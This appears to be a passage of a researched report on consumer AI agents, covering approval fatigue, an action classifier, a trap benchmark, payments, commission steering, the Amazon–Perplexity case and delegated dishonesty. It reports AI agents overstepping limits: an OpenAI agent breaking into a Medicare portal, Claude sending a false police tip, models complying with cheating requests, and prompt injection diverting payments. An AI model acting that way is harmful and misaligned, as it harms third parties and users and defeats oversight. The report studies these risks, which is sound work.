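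The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and they worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Programmers protecting their own work might catch more. But the low stakes don't explain why testers got worse during a session, since the stakes stayed the same throughout. Part of that decline could come from differences between people, if the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who rushed.

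Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules approving certain commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

People reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so these rates don't directly measure attention. Still, the difference suggests that users will engage with a decision if it is rare and they understand what depends on it.

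### What Anthropic changed

To reduce the number of approval prompts, Anthropic first put Claude Code in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where the agent can read files and change those in its own workspace but can't use the network by default. Most actions inside the sandbox no longer need approval, so the number of prompts fell by 84%.

It then built auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) takes over most approvals. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue persuasively for a bad action. It doesn't receive web pages or files either, so an attacker's text in them can't influence it directly.

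The classifier works in two stages. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one reconsiders what the first has flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

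In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user told the agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it has to check with the user. The user therefore sees few prompts, and those are more likely to matter.

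Anthropic ran the classifier on the 1,053 dangerous commands it had shown to the testers. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It missed six of the 143 that the testers had caught, so requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Human review added almost nothing on these commands, but they were dangerous whatever the user wanted. A classifier is less likely to outperform a person at spotting an invitation to the wrong Sam, because only the user knows which Sam is the friend.

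Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and Anthropic was testing a product it sells. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In late October it began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, so the change now affects people who aren't programmers.

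### How experienced users supervise an agent

Experienced users manually approve fewer of an agent's actions but interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and after about 750 sessions the share was above 40%. The share of work steps that users interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%.

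Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may interrupt more often without being more watchful, because interrupting is the only way to object once approvals are switched off. Someone who approves each step can simply refuse a bad one. Anthropic warns that this style of supervision requires enough skill and attention to notice an agent going off course, and that it works less well for people running several agents.

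People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. Its questions more often offered a choice between approaches (35%) than requested permission (11%).

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to attribute the main decisions in about 400,000 sessions to either the user or Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% about how to do it. Users with more expertise in the task delegated more at a time. Each of their instructions led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's.

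Programmers can fairly safely let an agent decide how to do a task because they can run tests and restore old versions. In personal errands, the agent's method often affects other people directly. If a user decides to hold a dinner and leaves the arrangements to the agent, for example, the agent might word a message to an old friend.

### Wajo's test of asking too much and too little

Asking the user to approve every action is safe but saves no time, while an agent that never asks will eventually do something its user would have refused. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both failures together in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*. All five researchers work for Wajo, which makes Fo, the personal assistant that performed best.

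The researchers built a simulated world of shops, restaurants, clinics and other businesses, with working websites, inboxes and phone lines. Simulated people wrote back to the agent, and a simulated user answered its questions. The test had 104 errands with realistic setbacks, such as a discount code that appeared only in the shopping cart. It also had 60 traps in which the agent could do something the user hadn't agreed to.

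Each trap had at least one matching control, which differed only in a detail that made acting correct. In one kind of trap, the user asked the agent to "see what Dana thinks" of a draft that the user hadn't approved for sending. The agent was supposed to ask before sending it, and the simulated user would then refuse. In the control, the user agreed, and the agent had to send the draft. An agent that refused everything would avoid the traps but fail the controls.

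The researchers ran every task three times on each system. They tested Fo, Fo without its guardrails (the checks that can hold or change a message before it is sent), and OpenClaw. They also tested three base models with the same tools as Fo but only a one-sentence instruction to act for the user. Fo runs on one of these models.

| System | Errands completed | Trap runs without a violation | Controls passed | User replies per trap run | User replies per control run |
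|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50% | 59% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 75% | 94% | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 72% | 94% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% | 0.82 | 0.42 |

Fo avoided the most violations, but its user had to reply more often. In 100 control runs, where the answer was always yes, the user replied about 42 times to Fo and 6 to 19 times to the base models. Some questions were necessary because in certain controls the user gave permission only when asked. Fo also failed slightly more controls, so it sometimes held back when it should have acted.

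Asking more often did not by itself make an agent safer, because an agent has to ask about the right actions. GLM 5.3 Flash received about twice as many replies from the simulated user as GPT-5.6 Sol but committed more violations. Replies are only a rough measure of questions, since the simulated user also replied when an agent reported on its work.

The privacy traps tested whether something the user had said privately would reach other people. In one, the agent had to tell a manager, Carla, that the user, Evan, needed a day off, without mentioning a relative's health. The base models avoided a violation in 62% to 82% of these runs, Fo without guardrails in 79%, and Fo in 91%. Fo without guardrails did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5.5 with its single sentence of instructions, so Fo's advantage on privacy came mostly from the guardrail. The model still wrote the diagnosis into the message,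 but the guardrail usually removed it before delivery.

In most of the messages it changed, that guardrail also removed something the user had asked to share, such as travel dates or a property's address. This didn't change any scores, but some recipients didn't get information they needed. A real landlord who never received the address would probably write back, and the user would have to sort it out.

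Removing all the guardrails lowered the share of trap runs without a violation from 94% to 88%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 13.9 percentage points, so the guardrails may have had no effect. If the estimate is right, they reduced violations with little inconvenience. They added about five replies per 100 trap runs and two per 100 control runs, and the share of errands completed hardly changed. Most of Fo's extra questions came from the rest of its harness.

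The records of the runs support having a check outside the agent. With its guardrails on, Fo still tried to send much the same unrequested emails as it had without them, including one to a landlord the user was only complaining about. The guardrail held each message until the user answered.

There are good reasons not to treat the scores as a ranking of products. Wajo built the winning agent and also designed the tasks and the scoring. Its staff reread every violation and judged that none of Fo's ten was a clear harm, while each base model had between 15 and 34 clear harms. OpenClaw lacked some of Fo's tools, which explains part of its low completion rate. Muse and Dots, the closest commercial rivals, weren't tested because outsiders have no way to run them on such tasks.

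The simulated user also never got tired. About 11% of its decisions were wrong, but the researchers excluded the 32 runs in which a mistake changed the result. In Anthropic's experiment, real people missed most of the dangerous commands. If people read Fo's questions as carelessly, some of the messages its guardrail held back would still go out.

### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) ask how much control people should ever give up to agents, and describe five levels of autonomy. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

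| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | When to use each part of the program | How each part works |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function | Which functions to carry out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code that it writes and runs | Nothing |

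Mitchell and colleagues searched product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports for the benefits and harms that people attribute to agents. They sorted these under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how each changes as autonomy increases. Some benefits grow because an agent that needs less guidance can help with more tasks. But the risks to privacy, security and safety also grow, because people can no longer check the decisions they hand over.

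Mitchell and colleagues oppose agents at the fifth level, full autonomy, because developers are less able to restrict what they do. At the first four levels, developers choose which functions the model can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for instance. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create functions that nobody anticipated, possibly including ones that get around its safeguards. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify this risk, and they recommend agents that leave people some control.

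Mitchell and colleagues argue that even a very capable AI should remain under some human control. They respond to supporters of fully autonomous systems, who argue that such systems could help explain human intelligence, make up for human error, or eventually solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Those supporters would have to show that the benefits depend on removing human control, and not just on the AI being capable.

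A more practical objection is that writing code is a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is. Claude Code writes and runs code, which puts it on the top level of the scale, but it can do only limited damage inside a sandbox without network access. An agent that writes no code but holds the user's bank login could do much more. Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude the sandboxed agent. That definition is better than the scale because it depends on whether anything outside the agent limits what it can do.

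The review also relies on reported benefits and harms, and doesn't measure how much risk each level adds. It's plausible that risk rises with each level, but the review can't show that it becomes unacceptable at the fifth.

Companies that sell agents tend to emphasise the drawbacks of too much oversight. Anthropic argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. It has a commercial interest in this position, but its experiment with the testers supports it. Mitchell and colleagues ask for working human control, including reliable ways to override an agent, but not for approval of every step, so Anthropic's argument doesn't really contradict theirs. Anthropic's sandbox is also a form of human control, since people decided in advance where the agent had to stop.

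### Is someone who approves everything in control?

Mitchell and colleagues support their case with a false alarm from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were flying towards North America. People discovered the error because they were prepared to doubt the computers and could check them against separate warning systems. A user who sees only an agent's own summary of what it plans to do has no independent information to check it against.

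One test of whether a person is in control of an agent is whether they would refuse a bad action if the agent proposed it. If they would, their approval is a real check, even if they have never had to refuse anything. If they would click "approve" regardless, the prompt delays the action without changing the outcome. By this test, most of the people in Anthropic's experiment had no control over the dangerous command, although all of them could have blocked it. The prompts may even have made things worse by creating a record that a human had agreed.

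A user who approves every command might still control the agent in other ways. They may have rejected its first plan, denied it access to their bank account and kept a copy of their files. Those choices change what the agent does even if the user reads no further approval prompts.

For the dinner, the agent could search, compare restaurants and write drafts without asking, then ask for approval once before sending anything. The approval request would be most useful if the harness, not the agent, took the details directly from the pending messages and showed all five addresses in full. The user would then have a good chance of noticing the wrong Sam.

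## Buying through an agent and whose interests it serves

An agent booking a restaurant table may have to pay a deposit. If it had the user's card number, it could spend up to the card's limit at any shop until someone noticed. Muse can instead pay with a single-use card issued through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe.

### How an agent pays through Link

Suppose an agent has to pay a $60 restaurant deposit. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes the process. The agent checks how the restaurant takes payment, then sends Link a spend request with the amount, the seller and a description of the purchase. The user approves it on Link's website or app with a fingerprint, a face scan or a passkey (a login key stored on the user's device). Link then gives the agent a one-time card number for the restaurant's payment form. On some checkout pages, the agent can instead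 enter a single-use token that fills in the payment details and addresses in one step.

The seller's website may still block the agent with a test meant to keep out bots, and the bank that issued the user's card may ask the user to confirm their identity. A completed purchase appears in the user's Link history, with a log of what the agent did.

With Link, the agent also has to ask the user to approve the new total if shipping or tax raises the price at checkout. If an error interrupts the request, the agent can resend it with the same identifying key, and Link won't create a second purchase.

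One weakness of the approval screen is that the agent writes the description the user reads. For card purchases, the agent also supplies the seller's name and web address, but when it uses a token, Link identifies the seller. An agent that mistakes a fake shop for a real one could therefore mislead the user, who would see a familiar name and a reasonable price.

Link currently requires approval for every purchase. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent can buy without asking. Buying without asking would suit weekly groceries, but the user could no longer stop a bad purchase before paying.

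### A signed record of what the user wanted

If an agent buys without asking, the shop and the bank need other evidence that the user agreed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025, provides this evidence through mandates, which are records with a cryptographic signature. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it no longer matches if someone alters the record. AP2 works with cards, bank transfers and stablecoins (digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money).

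The protocol has separate mandates for the user's instructions, the contents of the cart and the payment. For a pair of running shoes, the instructions might set a size and a maximum of $120, and the cart would list a particular pair at $110. In a dispute, the bank could compare the two and see, for example, whether the agent had bought the wrong size.

Signatures can't make an instruction more precise. If the user asked only for "good running shoes", almost any pair would match. The signed records would prove that the user authorised a purchase and that the agent made one, but not that the agent chose well or that the shop was honest.

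### Who pays when a purchase goes wrong

Link puts most of the risk of a bad choice on the user. According to its help page, the user approves only the proposed amount and is responsible for every purchase, "even if they accidentally purchase a different product" from the one the agent showed them. The page directs complaints to different companies depending on the problem.

| What went wrong | Whom the user contacts | What may reduce the loss |
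|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the wrong product | The agent's provider, or the merchant for a return | The merchant's return policy |
| The merchant sent the wrong item, a damaged one or nothing | The merchant, then Link if there is no reply after 48 hours | A refund, or insurance on eligible purchases |
| The charge was duplicated or higher than the approved amount | Link | Link's review of the payment |
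| Someone used the wallet without permission | Link | Reporting it quickly, and consumer law |

Link sends users to the agent's provider because the provider's agent made the shopping decision, but the referral doesn't oblige the provider to give a refund. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) generally caps the company's own liability at the greater of $200 or the price of the order, subject to consumer law.

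It is harder to settle who bears the loss when a seller deceives the agent. Suppose a fake shop persuades the agent to buy a phone that doesn't exist, and the user approves the $400 charge. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card charges to $50, but the user authorised this one. They would have to dispute the charge on the grounds that the phone never arrived. Stripe's terms make the merchant responsible for fraud, but a fake merchant is unlikely to pay, so the user may depend on the bank to recover the money.

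The one-time card at least stops the fake shop from charging again. When Meta launched Muse, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that agents could "even deplete bank accounts", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Meta wants its new AI agent to run your digital life*. Link makes this less likely for card purchases by limiting spending per purchase, per day and per 30 days. These limits don't apply to money the agent can reach in other ways, such as through a saved bank login.

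Meta describes Muse as the first agent covered by Link's purchase protections, which include cover for lost or damaged goods, price drops and a return guarantee. Link offers these only to US residents, and only for eligible goods and digital subscriptions, so a restaurant deposit probably wouldn't be covered. Link's *What’s not covered for refund guarantee protection?* lists used and customised items among the exclusions. A user may well get their money back if the agent orders a plain shirt in the wrong colour, but probably not if it misspells the name on an engraved watch.

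### How an agent could steer a purchase honestly

An agent can also make a purchase that looks fine but serves its provider better than its user. Meta, for example, is exploring ways to make money from commerce. If it took a share of each sale through Muse, it would earn more when Muse bought from merchants who paid a higher share.

Suppose two shops sell the same headphones, one for $100 and the other for $103. The second pays the agent's provider a commission of 8%, or $8.24, and the first pays nothing. If the agent buys from the second shop, the user loses $3 and the provider gains $8.24. Few people would notice or complain about $3, but across 10 million such purchases users would lose $30 million.

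The provider could steer the purchase without making the agent lie. It could have the agent search only shops that pay commission, so the $100 offer never appeared. It could have the agent search every shop but list the paying ones first, since models, like people, may favour options listed early. It could also make one merchant the default when the user hasn't named a shop. In each case, the agent could truthfully report that it had found the headphones at a well-reviewed shop for $103.

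An agent can also steer users towards certain merchants without anyone planning to favour them. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, merchants paid a fee on completed sales, and OpenAI said that the fee did not influence product results. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they supported the new checkout. This is reasonable because a purchase that works is more useful to the customer than one that fails, but it also favours the merchants whose sales earn OpenAI a fee.

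People who search a shop's website themselves can see which results are sponsored and scroll past them. If they delegate the search, the agent shows them one product to approve. Its log may list the pages it opened, but it won't list the shops it never considered. To find out whether they were steered toward that product, users would have to repeat the search by hand.

Researchers could look for steering by giving an agent the same errand many times and changing only the commission. If its choices changed too, the commission would be influencing them. Outsiders usually can't change or even see the commissions, so this test would need the provider's cooperation.

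Agents could also reduce the steering that shoppers already face. Online marketplaces sell prominent places in their search results. An agent could ignore these adverts and compare prices across more shops than a person would have time to visit. Whether people benefit depends on who pays the agent's provider and how well the agent resists sellers' attempts to influence it.

### Experiments with agents as buyers

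*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, tested how well agents shop in a simulated market. The researchers gave 100 customer agents requests, such as a meal with particular dishes, and had 300 business agents compete for the orders. The customer agents searched the market, messaged businesses, received offers and paid. The researchers then compared the value of each customer's purchase with its price.

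The best models came close to the ideal result when the search gave them a good shortlist, but did worse as the market grew. Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. A provider that controlled which offers arrived first could therefore influence many purchases without changing the offers themselves.

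The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the customers with fake credentials, claims of popularity and prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these, but prompt injection led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the manipulative businesses.

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop with ordinary product pages and randomly varied products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each. Agents strongly preferred certain positions on the page, but the preferred position differed between models and even between versions of the same model. They avoided products labelled as sponsored and favoured ones the shop endorsed. When a seller's AI rewrote a product's description to suit the customer's request, the product could gain a significant share of sales.

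Some websites use dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they didn't intend. For example, a site may add insurance to a shopper's cart in advance. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), Cuvin, Zhu and Yang tested agents on 700 tasks containing dark patterns. The patterns led agents to the outcome the designer wanted in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were more susceptible.

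These experiments used models from 2025. Newer models resist familiar prompt injections much better, so a repeat of the Microsoft experiment would probably result in fewer stolen payments. Bias towards early offers may be harder to remove, because some offer always comes first and nothing about it looks like an attack. A harness could reduce the bias by collecting several offers and shuffling them before the model chooses, though the purchase would take longer.

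### Should an agent owe its user loyalty?

In many countries, a person who acts for another has a legal duty of loyalty. A human agent who buys a house for a client, for example, must put the client's interests first and can't take a secret payment from the seller. An AI agent can't owe this duty because it isn't a legal person, so proposals would place the duty on the provider.

In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues argued that developers should treat loyalty to the user as a design goal and disclose conflicts of interest. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Richards and Hartzog proposed a broader legal duty that would bar companies people trust with their data from using it, or designing products, against those people's interests. Applied to shopping, such a duty would at least forbid a provider from choosing the $103 headphones to earn the commission.

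Companies don't automatically take on this duty when they handle someone's purchases. Stripe states in its consumer terms that they create no "agency relationship" between the company and the user. This is reasonable for Stripe, which provides the wallet and doesn't choose the products, but a provider whose agent does choose them could try to use a similar clause.

Khan and Pozen gave the best-known objections to duties of this kind in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They were writing about social media companies, whose directors already owe duties to shareholders. They argued that if a company earns its money by influencing users, a duty to put users first would conflict with its whole business. They also worried that a vague promise of loyalty could replace stricter rules on how such companies operate.

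The user's interests are also hard to define. One person wants the cheapest headphones, while another would pay $3 more for faster delivery. The agent has to guess, and a court couldn't easily tell a loyal guess from a disloyal one. Banning all commissions could also make agents more expensive, which matters because most Muse users can currently use it for free.

Narrower rules would avoid some of these problems. A law could ban providers from ranking products by commission and require them to disclose which shops they searched. It could also let auditors vary the commissions and check whether the agent's choices change. Disclosure alone would do less. A notice that the provider "may earn a commission" wouldn't tell the user whether the commission had affected this purchase, and people who have stopped reading approval prompts are unlikely to read the notice.

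### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Shops have their own interests in how agents buy, and some want to keep outside agents away. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. The Assistant could sign in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders.

Amazon had warned Perplexity before and after Comet's launch that Perplexity's agents did not have permission to use the store. It also objected that Comet did not identify itself. A browser normally sends websites a short line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the software. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that Amazon wanted Perplexity to show in this line when the Assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block it.

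Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that customers could let Perplexity use their accounts, but only Amazon could let Perplexity use Amazon's computers. Judge Maxine Chesney found that this argument was likely to succeed and in March 2026 ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off the site. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

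Perplexity argued that its customers had a right to choose their own AI. According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, it also pointed out that Amazon had shown no lost sales or dissatisfied customers from the eight months Comet had operated freely. Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, reported that Perplexity accused Amazon of protecting its own AI tools and its chance to "bombard" shoppers with adverts. Amazon's concern for its customers is hard to separate from its concern for its revenue here, because an agent that doesn't look at adverts could reduce Amazon's revenue by saving customers money.

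On August 4, 2026, the appeals court lifted the ban. It concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was probably accessing Amazon's computers. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the judges treated the Assistant as a tool, not a person. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using an agent.

The decision depended on how the Assistant worked. It sent screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which sent back instructions, and the customer's own computer then communicated with Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns of greater legal risk for agents that don't go through the user's computer. Muse and Dots normally run on cloud computers, so Meta and OpenAI may get less protection from the ruling than Perplexity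 did.

Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 judges, giving the example of a customer who tells the Assistant only to "order paper towels". It argued that the customer never chose Amazon, so Perplexity "made all the decisions and took all the actions", as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reported. The argument has force because a user who delegates the choice of shop leaves that decision to software the provider controls. This also strengthens the concern about the provider's conflict of interest. If the provider makes the decisions, it is harder for it to argue that the user alone should answer for them.

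The court also considered Amazon's complaint that the Assistant might not find the best price or product. It called this harm to Amazon abstract, reasoning that customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use. That may be true when an agent orders the wrong towels, but a customer who pays $3 too much is less likely to blame anyone, because they won't know they overpaid.

On September 10, the appeals court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerned only a temporary order. The August decision returned the case to the lower court and left open claims under contract and tort law. In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. McCarthy (2026) welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions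 on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, but the law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on the same post, asked where it leaves Perplexity's users. If they are the ones accessing the site, Amazon might sue them or, more plausibly, close their accounts.

Goldman sees problems with either outcome. If every website can set binding conditions on visits, users could break a contract by sending an agent to a shop whose terms they haven't read. But if websites can't refuse agents, they lose one way to protect themselves against hostile software. Shopify, which runs online stores for other businesses, has tried a compromise. Digiday reports that Shopify's policy requires agents that buy for people to include a human review step and directs their developers to use Shopify's own checkout.

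## Harm to other people and who answers for it

An agent can harm people who never chose to deal with it, such as someone it falsely accuses in an email or a restaurant owner who holds a table for guests who never arrive. Sometimes the user wants the harm or the money it brings, and sometimes neither the user nor the developer wanted it. A person who uses an agent to commit fraud has still committed fraud, but after an accident the person harmed may have nobody obvious to blame.

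### Whether delegation makes people less honest

People often pass up money they could get dishonestly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Delegation could weaken this restraint by letting them ask for a result without asking for the lie that produces it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested this. In the main game, participants saw ten die rolls and reported each number. They were paid one cent per point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had seen.

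The researchers assigned 597 people in the United States either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple machine in one of three ways.

| Type of instruction | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reported each roll personally | 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number the machine should report for each roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
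| A goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat with rules, a participant had to enter something like "if the roll is 1, report 6", which is hard to see as anything but a lie. With the dial, they could ask for profit without telling the machine to misreport the roll. In a second experiment, with 801 people, those in the three delegation groups could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half delegated, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as in the first experiment.

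The 15% figure partly reflects the design of the dial. It had seven settings and the researchers counted only one as honest, so someone who set it at random would have looked honest 14% of the time. The overall result held when they relabelled the dial and when they compared the numbers reported, but neither check rules out the possibility that some people set the dial carelessly. The drop from 95% to 75% with explicit rules is harder to explain this way, and the researchers had not expected it.

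People instruct today's agents in ordinary language, which can be exact or vague. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a language model. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and they asked for no more cheating from the model than from the human agent.

The AI agents complied with requests to cheat far more often than the human agents did. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. About half of the human agents who received such requests refused and reported honestly, although the researchers paid them to comply.

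The team then repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which people earned money by sorting numbers and declared their income. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross, so hiding income took money from a charity. The models complied with about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two games, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating. This time people did request slightly more cheating from the machines. On average, they asked machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

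Warnings made the models more honest, but most worked well only on GPT-4, which usually refused to cheat in the die game after any of them. The other three models mostly kept cheating until the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's message. A provider can't easily do the same, because it would need a separate ban for every way of cheating, and a user who wants to cheat won't add one.

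The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so the 98% figure is poor evidence about current agents, and the tax game appears to be the closest to a replication so far. The findings about people should last longer because they don't depend on the model. Not all of them link delegation to dishonesty. An earlier experiment, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found that delegating made people more cooperative in a game where a group had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. One possible reason is that people who give their instructions in advance can't give in to temptation halfway through. In both the die and tax studies by Köbis and colleagues, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

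People often state everyday errands as goals, the form of instruction that led to the most cheating. A user might tell an agent to get as much as possible for an old car, and the agent might write an advertisement that leaves out a crash. The buyer would lose money, and the user could truthfully say that they never asked for a lie. Something similar has already happened with older software. Köbis and colleagues mention a rent-setting program, marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", that engaged in unlawful price fixing.

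### Criminals with agents

Some users set out to hurt people, and agents make this easier. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The security company CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents. One group gave an agent little more than a target (a healthcare organisation in Argentina), and the agent found a way in within 90 minutes.

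Businesses in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily average rose from about 10 to about 52. The total number of people affected since April is about 260 million, roughly twice Japan's population, because many people were counted more than once.

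Nobody has published how many of these cases involved AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but the official count covers every kind of unauthorised access. The cases are also dated by when they were reported, so some of the break-ins may have happened earlier. Still, the increase began at about the same time as the one the NCSC observed.

The NCSC found nothing new in the attackers' methods and thinks ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. The victims are therefore likely to include many organisations that neglected their security because they seemed too small or dull to attack. When an attack costs almost nothing, an attacker no longer has to choose between targets. Breaking into a computer is a crime whether or not an agent does it, so the law is fairly clear, but it is harder to find the person who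 gave the instructions.

### Two cases in which nobody wanted the harm

In June 2026, an agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how the agent tried to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, failed, and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Early on June 19 it broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or other personal information.

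A month later, on July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages had a form for sending police tips about the case. The model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". The website marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up.

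The two agents went wrong in different ways. The Medicare agent looked for a way around an obstacle. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls this "persistence" and gives it as the reason for most of the cases it disclosed in October. The model in Philadelphia faced no obstacle but filled a gap in its instructions badly. An agent might make a similar mistake by sending an email when the user forgot to say they wanted to check it first.

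Both organisations waited almost twelve weeks to hear about it.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | June 19 | July 18 |
| Developer told those affected | September 10 | October 7 |
| Delay | 83 days | 81 days |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. Its security team had recorded the breach by August 12, but the company took another 29 days to report it. It emailed the report to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The Philadelphia police called Anthropic's delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

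Finding such cases is hard because developers run many tests. OpenAI's search covered billions of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 records that found three break-ins by Claude models but missed a fourth, from January, because it left out the relevant set of records. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records and found no others as serious. The number of tests explains much of the time before discovery, but it does not explain why OpenAI took a month to send an email.

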